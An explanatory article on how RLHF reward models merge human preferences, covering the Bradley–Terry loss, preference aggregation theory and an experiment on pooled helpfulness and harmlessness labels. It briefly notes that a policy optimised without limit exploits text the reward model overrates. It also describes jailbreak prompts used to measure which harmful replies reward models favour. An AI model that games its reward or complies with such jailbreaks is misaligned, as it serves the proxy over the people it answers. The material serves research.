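# Reward models as aggregators of human preferences, and the problem of defining their ideal behaviour

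## What a reward model is and what its score contains

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number representing how good people would find the response. Companies that build AI assistants train reward models on records of human choices between responses, then use the scores to train the language model that answers users. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known when OpenAI announced that it had trained ChatGPT this way.

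The method exists because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. A thermostat can learn from a simple rule that gives it a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target temperature, an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). No such rule exists for a kind reply or a clear explanation, but people can usually tell which of two replies they like better, and they find that much easier than writing a good reply.

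### From one choice to a trained model

In *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of the same book, Lambert describes asking Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o in February 2025 for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One poem (A) is in neat couplets and ends with the fish meeting each day with love and grace. The other (B) is looser and builds on the goldfish's supposed three-second memory, which makes every lap of the bowl feel new. Neither poem is correct or incorrect. A company might show both to an annotator, a person whose judgements of responses become training data.

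Most interfaces ask annotators how strongly they prefer one response to the other. Some offer a five-point scale from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and Anthropic's early work on Claude used an eight-point scale with no tie. Developers usually discard this detail before training. Lambert's chapter *Preference Data* reports that Anthropic, like others, reduced its scale to a binary signal. Each training example then contains only the prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. It doesn't record why the annotator preferred A, or whether the preference was slight or strong. "Chosen" means only that the annotator judged the response better than the alternative shown, so if both responses to a factual question are wrong, one of them is still marked as chosen.

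To build the reward model, developers take an existing language model, usually one they have already tuned to follow instructions, and attach a small layer that converts its internal representation of the text into a single number. They run it once on the prompt with A and once on the prompt with B, which gives two scores, r_A and r_B. To relate two scores to one choice they need a rule, and the standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assigns each item a positive strength and assumes that the chance of A winning is A's share of the two strengths added together. If the strength is the exponential of the score, this becomes

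P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Training then adjusts the model to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. That amounts to minimising the following loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

loss = log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen))

(In their history of the method, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *Entangled Preferences*, print the two scores in the opposite order. This is a slip, since minimising their version would push rejected responses above chosen ones.)

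Suppose the model gives A a score of 2.39 and B a score of 1.00. The formula converts the gap of 1.39 into an 80% chance that an annotator prefers A. The loss is 0.22 if the annotator chose A and 1.61 if they chose B, so training changes the model's parameters more when the annotator makes a choice to which the model gave a low probability.

Adding 100 to both scores leaves the gap at 1.39 and the prediction at 80%, so no amount of comparison data could distinguish the two versions. A score of 2.39 therefore means nothing by itself. Annotators also compare only responses to the same prompt, so the training data do not determine how scores for different prompts compare. For example, a poem that scores 2.39 is not in any defined sense better than a piece of tax advice that scores 1.50.

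The gap also doesn't show whether the 20% comes from settled disagreement between people or from one person's indifference. If ten annotators compare the poems and eight pick A, the loss on this pair is smallest at a gap of 1.39. The best gap is the same if a single annotator wavers and picks A in eight of ten sittings.

The last stage trains the policy, the language model that produces the responses. The policy responds to prompts, the reward model scores the responses, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Lambert counts 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for this final stage in the paper on InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became standard.

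If the policy chased the score without limit, it would sooner or later find text that the reward model overrates, because the score is only a proxy for what people like. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting point:

maximise: average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To calculate it, divide the probability the policy gives a response by the probability the starting model gave it, take the logarithm, and average over the responses the policy writes. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

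The size of β strongly affects how far the trained policy reflects disagreement among annotators. For a policy that solves this problem exactly, the odds of writing A rather than B are the starting model's odds multiplied by exp((r_A − r_B)/β). With β at 1, a reward gap of 1.39 multiplies the odds by four. With β at 0.1, it multiplies them by about a million. Real training stops short of the exact solution but pushes in the same direction. So when β is small, even if the reward model accurately represents an 80–20 split, the policy trained on it may almost never write the poem that a fifth of the annotators wanted.

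### What goes into the number

Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from his 2026 course on the subject, lists what a reward model compresses into its single output. The list starts with the ways a response can be good, here called objectives: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste. The annotator who chose the first goldfish poem may have liked the rhymes or the warmth, or may have been irritated by the joke about memory. The reward model has to infer the reason from many thousands of other choices, most of them made by other people about other prompts.

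Annotators follow long instructions, covering corner cases and priorities, that the company buying the data and the vendor supplying the annotators have agreed on. OpenAI released its instructions for InstructGPT, which explain over several pages how to rank responses by whether they are helpful, truthful and harmless, but most companies keep theirs private. So the score reflects both the annotators' taste and a company's written standard for a good answer, in proportions that nobody has measured. Lambert and colleagues ask whether professional annotators follow their instructions or their own values. Outsiders have had little chance to find out. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released all of its human preference data along with the methods they used to collect it.

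The interface also affects which answers people choose. A scale without a midpoint forces people who have no preference to pick a side, and Lambert recalls ChatGPT offering him two answers so similar in content that any choice between them would have been mostly noise. Response speed can matter too, since users may think a reasoning model is less intelligent if it replies too fast. Lambert calls interface design more an art than a science, and few researchers have studied how small design changes affect people's choices.

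Some of what the score contains is annotator bias. Annotators can put too much weight on the opening words of a response, and they tend to favour long answers and answers that flatter their own opinions. In his newsletter, Interconnects, Lambert argues that even well-instructed annotators will shift over time, for reasons such as two well-documented effects: people come to like what they see often, and the pleasure of anything new wears off. The loss, however, treats all comparisons as independent draws from one fixed set of preferences.

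A reward model starts as a language model already trained on a vast amount of text, so part of what shapes its scores does not come from the annotators. Their comparisons are entirely relative, and the only grounding for the scores, as Lambert puts it in the same post, is that earlier training. He did not think "societally-conscious engineers" would be happy with this, given where the text comes from.

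Most of these influences affect the judgement but are not part of the reward model's input. They are called hidden context, which includes who judged, by which criterion, under which instructions and in what mood. Lambert compares this to learning one reward function in an environment that has several, with no label to show which was active.

How often reward models agree with people gives a rough sense of the scale of the problem. Lambert and colleagues put the figure at about 60 to 75% in three papers from 2020 to 2022, where chance would give 50%. Part of the shortfall surely comes from carelessness and near-ties, and part from people wanting different things, but an accuracy figure cannot separate the two.

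### Costs, rewards and preferences

The "entangled preferences" in the title of Lambert, Gilbert and Zick's 2023 paper are human preferences that engineers have come to treat as if they were costs or rewards. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick think that preferences, costs and rewards are three different kinds of thing, and that RLHF's confusion of them comes from the fields it grew out of.

In control engineering, a cost is a formula that an engineer writes down, such as the energy a machine uses or its distance from a target, and it has a definite best value. The word reward comes from the psychology of animal learning, and in reinforcement learning it means a signal that the environment returns, such as points in a game. The learner may not know the rule behind the signal, but the same action in the same situation brings the same reward. Costs and rewards are similar, since changing the sign of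 a cost gives a usable reward. A preference differs more from both, because it belongs to a person and changes with time, context and wording, and a modeller has only a function fitted to past measurements of it.

Treating rewards, costs and preferences alike depends on combining two lines of thought. The older one holds that wants can be measured on a single scale. It runs from the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which recommended weighing a good or an evil by its probability, through Jeremy Bentham's calculus of pleasures and Frank Ramsey's 1931 work on belief and preference, to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1947 proof that one utility function can represent preferences that obey a few axioms. The other is optimal control, where Richard Bellman's equation of 1957 gave engineers a way to calculate the best course of action from known rewards. RLHF combined the two by applying an optimiser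 from control theory to scores learned from human choices. The guarantees of control theory do not carry over, because they hold for a single, stable reward function. A reward or cost function can usually identify an optimal behaviour, but Lambert, Gilbert and Zick hold that a model of human preferences never can.

The paper's argument draws on intellectual history, not experiments. The paper shows that a justification is missing, which is weaker than showing a failure. Lambert calls the Bradley–Terry form a useful approximation that often works well, but in his lecture he names the reduction of preferences to rewards as the root cause of many of the "unsolvable" biases in RLHF. That seems too strong, because an annotator who likes long answers would distort any record of their judgements, whatever theory the optimiser came from.

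Lambert and colleagues divide the premises they list into assumptions, which theorists state openly, and presumptions, which practitioners rely on without stating them. Three of the six presumptions concern what a reward model's score contains.

Training a reward model on pairwise choices presumes that those choices can serve as a basis for human values. But a choice between two poems about goldfish is at best evidence of a preference. The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1973 that people's choices do not always reflect their preferences. An annotator might pick the poem in couplets because it is quicker to read, while thinking the other is better written. Values are another step removed, and the training example does not record whether the choice reflected the annotator's values, a preference, or neither.

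The more central presumption is that many people's preferences fit in one model. The loss adds up comparisons without regard to who made them, and a standard reward model has no input for the annotator's identity. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick ask whether developers should treat disagreement between annotators as noise or as a signal. They warn that reducing groups to their mean can squash beliefs that do not cluster around one point, particularly those of underrepresented groups. Using the Bradley–Terry loss settles this question by default rather than on principle, because a model with one score per response has to give everybody the same score.

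A reward model may contain preferences that come from its pretrained model as well as those in the data its makers collected. The 2023 paper raises this as a suspicion, without a result, and lists it among the open questions. It proposes swapping the pretrained model while keeping the comparisons fixed, to see how the reward model changes.

### Reward models in 2026

Learned reward models are no longer the only source of rewards in this part of training. Lambert now describes RLHF as one component among several, and the fastest-moving of the others uses rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or code passes its tests. These rewards don't depend on an annotator's taste, at least when the answer is scored. Developers often combine the two kinds of reward. DeepSeek's recipe for R1, the model that made checkable rewards popular, ends with a stage that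 uses both checkable rewards and preference-trained reward models to refine the model for general use.

When no program can check a response, developers can now replace the human annotator and even the reward model. They can have a language model judge responses, with or without a rubric, which is a list of criteria for the particular prompt. Direct preference optimization, a method from 2023, trains the policy on pairs of chosen and rejected responses without a separate reward model. It is not publicly known how much of the preference data behind the latest systems comes from people and how much from AI judges.

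Rubrics, AI judges and direct preference optimization all still merge preferences. Someone has to decide how much each line of a rubric counts, and an AI judge's ratings reflect preferences from its own training. Direct preference optimization still trains a model on the same kind of binary choice, and Lambert and colleagues expected it to make the encoding of values harder to inspect, because there is no separate reward model to examine.

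When Jan Leike and colleagues set out reward modelling as a research programme in 2018, they claimed that, given enough feedback, it was agnostic about ethics, the user's preferences and the legal framework. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick reply that whoever builds the application must then specify whose preferences count and with what weight. A company that trains on pooled comparisons has made that decision even if nobody discussed it. This raises the questions of what merging preferences does to conflicting objectives and to people who disagree, and what target a reward model's scores should match, so that a departure from it would count as an error.

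## How several objectives are merged into one score

An annotator who picks a blunt, accurate answer over a kind, vague one gives up some kindness for accuracy, but doesn't say how much kindness a given gain in accuracy is worth. If people made such trade-offs consistently, a reward model could learn them from people's choices and would not need to merge separate objectives. The standard argument that a single number can represent this trade-off comes from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

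### The case for one number

The theorem concerns preferences between gambles. A gamble is a list of possible outcomes with a chance attached to each, and a sure outcome is a gamble with a chance of 1. In plain words, the four axioms listed in LessWrong's *VNM Theorem*, a page on an online forum about rationality, are these:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, a person prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
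- Transitivity: a person who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if a person ranks A above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to them as B.
- Independence: if a person prefers A to B, they still prefer A when each is one prize in an otherwise identical gamble.

If a person's preferences meet all four conditions, we can give every outcome a number, called its utility, such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. Only the zero point and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as with temperature.

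A policy is a gamble in this sense because, for a given prompt, it produces each possible response with a definite probability. These probabilities are objective chances, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* interprets the probabilities in the theorem the same way. Training pushes the policy towards a higher average reward. So if annotators' preferences satisfy the axioms, and their choices reveal those preferences, training needs only one number per response, however many objectives the annotators had in mind. Lambert and colleagues accept that the theorem justifies building such a reward function in theory, but they doubt that its conditions hold.

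Even if the theorem's assumptions hold, it covers one person at a time and gives no utility function for a group. RLHF annotators also never choose between gambles. To measure how good someone finds a refusal, an experimenter would have to offer it against a lottery between an excellent answer and a dangerous one, and vary the odds until the person was indifferent. Annotators instead compare two finished responses, and the Bradley–Terry formula sets the spacing of the scores from how often people choose each one. A response that every annotator finds slightly better therefore gets a larger lead than one that three-quarters of them find far better.

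### Objections to the axioms

Completeness fails if some goods are incomparable. The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a person who could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem equally good either. If they were, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and that seems wrong too. Ruth Chang calls this the small-improvement argument and uses it in *The possibility of parity* (2002) to argue that "better", "worse" and "equally good" do not exhaust the ways two things can compare.

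The same pattern could easily arise with responses. Suppose someone asks for an opinion of their first novel. Reply A is frank, reply B is encouraging, and A+ is reply A with a clumsy sentence repaired. Annotators split evenly between A and B, and between A+ and B, but 95% choose A+ over A. No three scores can reproduce those figures, because two replies that tie with B must have the same score as B, and so must tie with each other. If annotators make each comparison equally often, the best-fitting scores predict that A+ beats B 66% of the time, that B beats A 66% of the time, and that A+ beats A only 79% of the time. The reward model would then predict that annotators prefer the encouraging reply B to the frank reply A, although they split evenly between the two.

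The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out the main views on what the small-improvement argument shows. One is that the two careers can be ranked, but people do not know the ranking. John Broome and others attribute the difficulty to vagueness, since "better" has borderline cases, as "bald" does. Chang holds that such things are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative, and their fields differ too much for them to be exactly equal. But we can imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Chang thinks that such a small difference cannot determine whether a sculptor is comparable with Mozart, so Michelangelo must be comparable with him too.

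The scores in the novel example fit badly whichever account is right, because all the accounts are consistent with the same recorded choices. But what a developer should do next depends on which account is right. If annotators just don't know which reply is better, more careful judging would eventually identify it. If the replies are on a par, there is no better reply to find, and training the policy to favour one of them is arbitrary.

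The other axioms have exceptions too. Some people think no gain in helpfulness could justify any chance of helping somebody build a weapon. They rank an excellent answer above a refusal and a refusal above a dangerous answer, but they would choose the refusal over any gamble between the other two, which violates continuity. James Griffin calls this kind of priority "trumping". It seems a smaller problem than incomparability, because these people can still rank every pair of options, and a very large penalty for the dangerous answer comes close to trumping in practice.

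An annotator who picks whichever response wins on more objectives can violate transitivity. Suppose response X scores 3, 2 and 1 for helpfulness, harmlessness and tone, Y scores 2, 1 and 3, and Z scores 1, 3 and 2. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each on two of the three objectives. Someone who likes two poems about goldfish equally, but would rather an assistant sometimes wrote one and sometimes the other, violates independence. If both poems receive the same reward, mixing them does not raise a policy's average reward.

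### What choices reveal

The argument for a single score also assumes that choices reveal preferences. Lambert and colleagues take from Sen's 1973 paper a distinction between choice, which concerns what a person wants, and preference, which concerns whether X is better than Y. A user who clicks on one of two draft cover letters is picking the one they want, while an annotator with written instructions on harmlessness is judging which response is better by somebody else's standard. Training a reward model on both kinds of record treats them as measurements of the same thing.

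A choice between two responses also doesn't reveal the reason for it, and an AI judge can choose correctly for bad reasons. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, had language models choose between two responses and explain why, then compared the explanations with critiques that people had written. About 20 to 30% of the correct choices came with flawed critiques. In one example, the judge picks the better account of the French Revolution but misses the errors in the other and calls both factually correct. Correct answers to mathematics problems very rarely came with flawed reasoning, since a wrong argument seldom leads to the right number, whereas a guess between two responses is right half the time.

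People also have preferences about their own preferences, as the economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in 1984. Lambert and colleagues cite him for the minority view that this makes preferences prohibitively hard to measure. For example, an annotator may enjoy flattering answers but wish that they didn't. Their choices then reflect the enjoyment, and a single score can't represent the wish separately. Hirschman regarded a change in tastes that follows this kind of reflection as a change in values (Bianchi, 2016). So if an annotator stops rewarding flattery halfway through a project, the later choices may be better evidence of what they value, but the standard loss gives the earlier ones equal weight.

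The axioms apply to one set of preferences at one time, but a dataset collects choices over weeks, through interfaces whose layout affects the answers. An annotator could satisfy all four axioms every day and still leave a record that no single ranking fits, if their preferences changed from one day to another.

### When an approximation is enough

These objections show that one number cannot represent people's preferences exactly. A developer can reply that the number only has to usually rank the responses a policy might write in the right order. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives this reply some mathematical support. It models each judgement as depending on the response and on hidden context, such as who judged and by which criterion, and compares the learned scores with each response's average utility over all those contexts. If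 hidden context, such as annotators' moods and slips, adds random noise that is independent for each response and has the same distribution for all of them, then with enough data the learned order matches the order of the averages, under a mild condition on the noise.

The result requires the noise to be the same for every response, and a conflict between objectives violates that condition. A judge of helpfulness and a judge of harmlessness will mostly agree about a soup recipe, but they may disagree completely about how to answer a question on picking locks.

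Siththaranjan and colleagues built a toy problem with this feature, in which options are numbered from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 is always worth its own number. From 0.8 upwards, an option is worth either twice its number or nothing, depending on a hidden coin toss. Every option is still worth its own number on average, so the best ones are at the top of the range. A standard reward model's scores instead closely tracked the Borda score, which is an option's average chance of winning a comparison. Options at 0.4 and 0.9 each win half their comparisons, so their Borda scores are equal, although the second is worth more than twice as much on average. The defence from approximation therefore holds for ordinary noise but fails for options whose value depends heavily on the criterion.

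### How pooled labels set a trade-off

Suppose a user asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. An assistant can refuse or give a full answer, which could prevent an accident or help someone cause one. In this invented example, judges of helpfulness prefer the full answer 90% of the time, and judges of harmlessness prefer it 5% of the time. If half the labels come from each group, the full answer wins 47.5% of comparisons and the reward model scores the refusal higher. If 60% of the labels are for helpfulness, the full answer wins 56% and gets the higher score. The full answer starts to score higher than the refusal when helpfulness labels exceed about 53% of the total.

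Reinforcement learning can turn that small difference into a large one. The score gap is −0.10 with the even mix and +0.24 with the 60–40 mix. If a policy starts out equally likely to write either response and the drift penalty β is 0.1, the formula for the exact solution implies that it will refuse about 73% of the time after training on the even mix, but answer about 92% of the time after training on the 60–40 mix.

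Merging labels can set a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness without anyone having decided how much harm to accept for a useful answer. The trade-off depends partly on the proportion of each kind of label, which could result from a budget or from which batch of data arrived in time. It also depends on how strongly the judges agree. In the even mix, the refusal wins because the judges of harmlessness agree more strongly (95 to 5) than the judges of helpfulness (90 to 10), although stronger agreement doesn't mean that harmlessness is more important.

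More labels of the same kind would not settle what the trade-off should be. If the refusal is worth 0 on both objectives and the full answer is worth 3 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, judges of helpfulness choose the answer and judges of harmlessness choose the refusal. They make the same choices if the answer is worth 1 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness, although its average value is then −1 instead of +1. Siththaranjan and colleagues use these numbers to prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

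### The helpfulness and harmlessness experiment

The same paper used HH-RLHF, a public dataset Anthropic released in 2022, to test the effect of pooling. Each entry is a conversation with two candidates for the assistant's last reply. In one part of the dataset annotators chose the more helpful and honest reply, and in the other they chose the more harmless one. Although the experiment is old and used a small, long-superseded base model, Llama-2-7B, it isolates the effect of mixing objectives unusually well.

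In the original data, most prompts in the helpfulness part were innocent requests, while most in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The prompt therefore indicated which criterion applied, so reward models trained on both parts could avoid the conflict between the two. To make the conflict harder to avoid, Siththaranjan and colleagues first had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. GPT-3.5's labels by the original criterion matched the human labels 63% of the time, about as often as Anthropic's researchers had agreed with the annotators.

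They then trained one reward model on the helpfulness labels, one on the harmlessness labels and one on both. They tested the models on 187 pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into giving a harmful response. One reply in each pair was safe and the other was one the assistant should have refused to write. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which a reward model scored the harmful reply higher. They also measured helpfulness accuracy, which is how often a model agreed with human annotators about which of two replies in HH-RLHF's helpfulness test set was more helpful.

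| Reward model | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

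The model trained on harmlessness almost never scored the harmful reply higher, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful reply higher in just over half the pairs, since a reply that does what the user asked looks more helpful than a refusal. The model trained on the pooled labels was a compromise. It was wrong on 47 of the 187 pairs, and its helpfulness accuracy was 4.4 points lower than the helpfulness model's.

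Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that training one reward model on two competing objectives is one cause of jailbreaks. They trained no policy, so the jailbreak rate measures which replies training would favour, not how an assistant would behave. The relabelling matters more for interpreting the result, because a reward model that gives a single score can still favour refusals on dangerous prompts and full answers on innocent ones, and models trained on the original labels already treated the two kinds of prompt differently. The experiment shows what happens when annotators judge the same kind of prompt by different criteria and the data do not record which criterion they used. This can easily happen outside the laboratory, for instance when annotators interpret the same instructions differently.

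### Predicting a distribution of scores

The last four rows of the table come from the paper's proposed remedy, distributional preference learning. These models predict a spread of scores for each response, meant to cover the scores the response would get in different hidden contexts. More data would not eliminate the spread, because it represents conflicting judgements rather than a shortage of them.

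In the mean-and-variance version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response and treats the scores as normally distributed. The predicted chance that an annotator prefers A to B is then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The categorical version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores between 0 and 1. Training adjusts either version so that a score drawn at random for the chosen response is likely to exceed one drawn at random for the rejected response. The two draws are independent, and this is a weakness, since a real annotator applies the same criterion to both responses.

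The spread gives a way to detect hidden context in a dataset. Siththaranjan and colleagues define

r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within a response's scores)

An r² of 1 would mean that the response text accounts for all the variation in scores, and lower values mean that hidden context accounts for more of it. For the mean-and-variance model, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on both together. For the categorical model, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both models had their lowest r² on the combined labels, even though neither had information about which criterion each label came from. But the categorical model's r² on harmlessness labels alone was 0.53, the same as the mean-and-variance model's on the combined labels, so a single r² means little without a comparison from the same kind of model.

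The spread can also change which response gets the higher score. The risk-averse rows in the table rank each response by the 0.01 quantile of its distribution, the score that 99% of the distribution lies above. For a normal distribution, this is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations. If a harmful reply has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and a refusal has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the harmful reply has the higher mean but the lower quantile (−0.33 versus 0.80). Siththaranjan and colleagues show this reversal for a prompt asking for an encyclopedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign.

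Risk-averse scoring reduced the categorical model's jailbreak rate from 32.1% to 13.4% with no loss of helpfulness accuracy. All of that gain came from using the quantile, because both distributional models did worse than the standard one when ranked by their means. But the rule penalises every response on which judgements conflict, which could include a frank political answer or an unusual poem as well as instructions for a crime. The jailbreak test could not detect this drawback. Someone also has to pick the quantile, which sets how much weight disagreement gets, though a developer can at least see and change that setting.

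Later models predict other kinds of distribution, such as a grid of quantiles. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) object that a normal distribution has a single peak, whereas people's ratings of a response often form separate clusters. Their model refines random noise into a score, and repeats this 32 times to build a distribution that can take any shape. It averaged 66.2 over five benchmarks, about the same as a model that predicts a mean and a variance (66.1). Skywork-Reward-V2, an ordinary reward model that gives each response one score, reached 76.9, though Wang and colleagues mark it as not directly comparable because of the scale of its training. Evidently, a model can score highly on these benchmarks without predicting a distribution.

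Their risk-averse results are also much weaker than those of 2023. Ranking responses by the mean minus 0.4 standard deviations improved selection by 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points. The milder penalty may explain part of the difference, but the test material probably explains more, since the 2023 prompts deliberately set helpfulness against harmlessness. Using the spread to decide when to withhold a judgement worked better. When the model skipped the 30% of decisions on which its distributions overlapped most, its accuracy on the remaining helpfulness and harmlessness decisions rose by 4.6 to 7.3 points.

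### Separate scores and their weights

If developers know which criterion annotators used, they can score each objective separately. Safe RLHF, a method that Josef Dai and colleagues published in 2023, trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then maximises helpfulness while keeping average harm below a limit. In HelpSteer, a series of datasets from Nvidia, annotators rate single responses on attributes such as helpfulness and correctness. ArmoRM, a reward model from 2024, predicts a rating for each of 19 attributes and combines the ratings with a gate, a small network that sets their weights according to the prompt.

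Reward models can predict human preferences better when they are given separate measurements of each response. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) tested ten language models as reward models on HH-RLHF, first on the text alone and then with four added measurements: response length, signs of a refusal, a toxicity score, and how closely the response matched the prompt. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored below 0.74 on the text alone and up to 0.84 with the measurements. Each measurement had little effect by itself, but their interactions mattered. This makes sense for refusals, which are good replies to some prompts and bad replies to others. The interactions suggest that giving each attribute one fixed weight would be too crude.

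Separate scores still have to be weighed against each other, because training a policy requires a ranking of whole responses. In Safe RLHF, someone sets the limit on harm. ArmoRM's gate learns its weights from pairs of chosen and rejected responses, so the mix of criteria behind those choices affects the weights, just as it affects an ordinary reward model. Wang and colleagues train their diffusion model on ArmoRM's data and take a plain average of the 19 attributes, which is also a decision about weights. If five attributes measured kinds of helpfulness and one measured harmlessness, a plain average would give helpfulness five times the weight.

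A weighted sum of scores can fail to select a good compromise, whatever the weights. Suppose a dangerous but complete answer scores 10 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, a useless refusal scores 0 and 10, and a cautious answer that leaves out the risky details scores 4 on both. If helpfulness has weight w and harmlessness 1 − w, with w between 0 and 1, the totals are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two is always at least 5, so no weighted sum selects the cautious answer, though many people would choose it. A rule that requires at least 3 on both objectives would select it.

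The problem comes from the linear form, not from using a single number. If each response is scored by the lower of its two ratings, the scores are 0, 0 and 4, and the cautious answer wins. A standard reward model could also learn to rank the cautious answer first, since its score can be any function of the text, provided that annotators judge each response as a whole and prefer that one. It would not learn this from pooled labels that each consider only one objective. If half the labels come from judges who look only at helpfulness and half from judges who look only at harmlessness, every pair of the three responses splits 50–50, and the reward model gives all three the same score.

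The weighted sum can still be defended. A policy that tosses a coin between the dangerous answer and the refusal averages 5 on each objective, which beats the cautious answer on both. If the ratings were true utilities and only averages mattered, the coin toss would be the better policy. People who reject it because half the users would get a dangerous answer care about each response, not only the average. Their view affects how a developer should write a safety limit, because a limit on average harm, like the one in Safe RLHF, could allow the coin-tossing policy, while a minimum harmlessness rating for every response would rule it out.

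## How disagreement between people becomes one ranking

When annotators who judge by the same criterion disagree, their labels may be noisy measurements of a shared truth, or they may reflect different values. Suppose 80% of annotators choose the first of two answers. If the question was a long multiplication, the other 20% probably made a mistake and would change their minds after checking. If the question was whether an assistant should share its opinion on assisted dying, they may have read both answers carefully and want a different kind of assistant.

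Collecting more labels helps only when the disagreement comes from annotators' mistakes. If each annotator is right more often than not, and their mistakes are independent, the majority becomes more reliable as labels accumulate. On assisted dying, more labels only give a more precise estimate of the 80–20 split. Overruling annotators who got the multiplication wrong still gives them the correct answer they wanted, but overruling the minority on assisted dying gives them an assistant they like less.

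Each of these interpretations has its own academic field, and *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) compares the two. In preference modelling, people are evaluators, and the Bradley–Terry model describes the noise in their judgements. In social choice theory, which studies voting and other collective decisions, people are voters, and a voting rule combines their ballots to pick a winner. Reward models take their mathematics from preference modelling. Halpern, Micha and colleagues point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that this approach treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise in observations of one truth. They grant that it has worked well on tasks where evaluators largely agree.

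The standard loss treats both kinds of disagreement alike, because it uses only how often annotators chose each response. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the fitted scores as the utilities of a "mythical user" who best explains everyone's choices but may not resemble any real person. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that even if each person's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model exactly, a single Bradley–Terry model cannot in general represent the pooled choices of people with different utilities. The fitted model is therefore generally a compromise, and there is a theorem about which compromise results.

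### The Borda theorem

In the 18th century, Jean-Charles de Borda proposed an election method in which each voter ranks the candidates, and each ranking gives a candidate one point for every rival below them. Dividing a candidate's total points by the largest possible total gives their Borda score, which is their average chance of winning a comparison with a rival.

The theorem concerns one prompt and a fixed set of responses. Suppose developers have unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over the pairs, and the reward model can give each response any score, independently of the others. Then the scores that minimise the Bradley–Terry loss rank the responses in the same order as their Borda scores.

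The proof is short. Write σ(x) for 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), the formula that turns a gap between scores into a predicted chance of winning. At the minimum of the loss, a tiny change to any one score makes no difference, so the slope with respect to each score is zero. For response A, this gives

sum over rivals Z of [σ(r_A − r_Z) − P(A preferred to Z)] = 0

The total number of wins the model predicts for A against its rivals equals the number A actually gets. The fit must therefore match each response's average win rate, although it can be wrong about every pair.

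Now take the function

f(t) = sum over all responses Z of σ(t − r_Z)

At t = r_A, this equals A's total wins plus ½, since A's comparison with itself contributes σ(0) = ½. The function is the same for every response and increases with t, so one response scores higher than another exactly when it has more wins.

Halpern and colleagues trace part of this argument, the equality between predicted and actual wins, to a 1929 paper on tournament results by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952 and Lester Ford in 1957, but they all assumed that the win rates came from a Bradley–Terry model, so that there were true scores to recover. Lowell Bruce Anderson and colleagues published something close to the modern theorem in 2009. Siththaranjan and colleagues restated it for RLHF in 2023, with win rates from people who want different things. *Jackpot! Alignment as a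 Maximal Lottery* (2025) repeats their proof in a simpler form.

An aggregation rule turns many people's preferences into one ranking. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) observes that a loss function can implement such a rule even when its designers meant to stay neutral about how to aggregate. People who adopted the Bradley–Terry loss were in effect choosing a voting system, though probably few of them thought of it that way.

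The theorem assumes that each score can be set freely, but a real reward model computes all its scores with the same parameters. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that if the score must be a linear function of a response's features, no rule can always reproduce the Borda ranking. The scores in the toy problem matched that ranking closely, but the problem had only one dimension.

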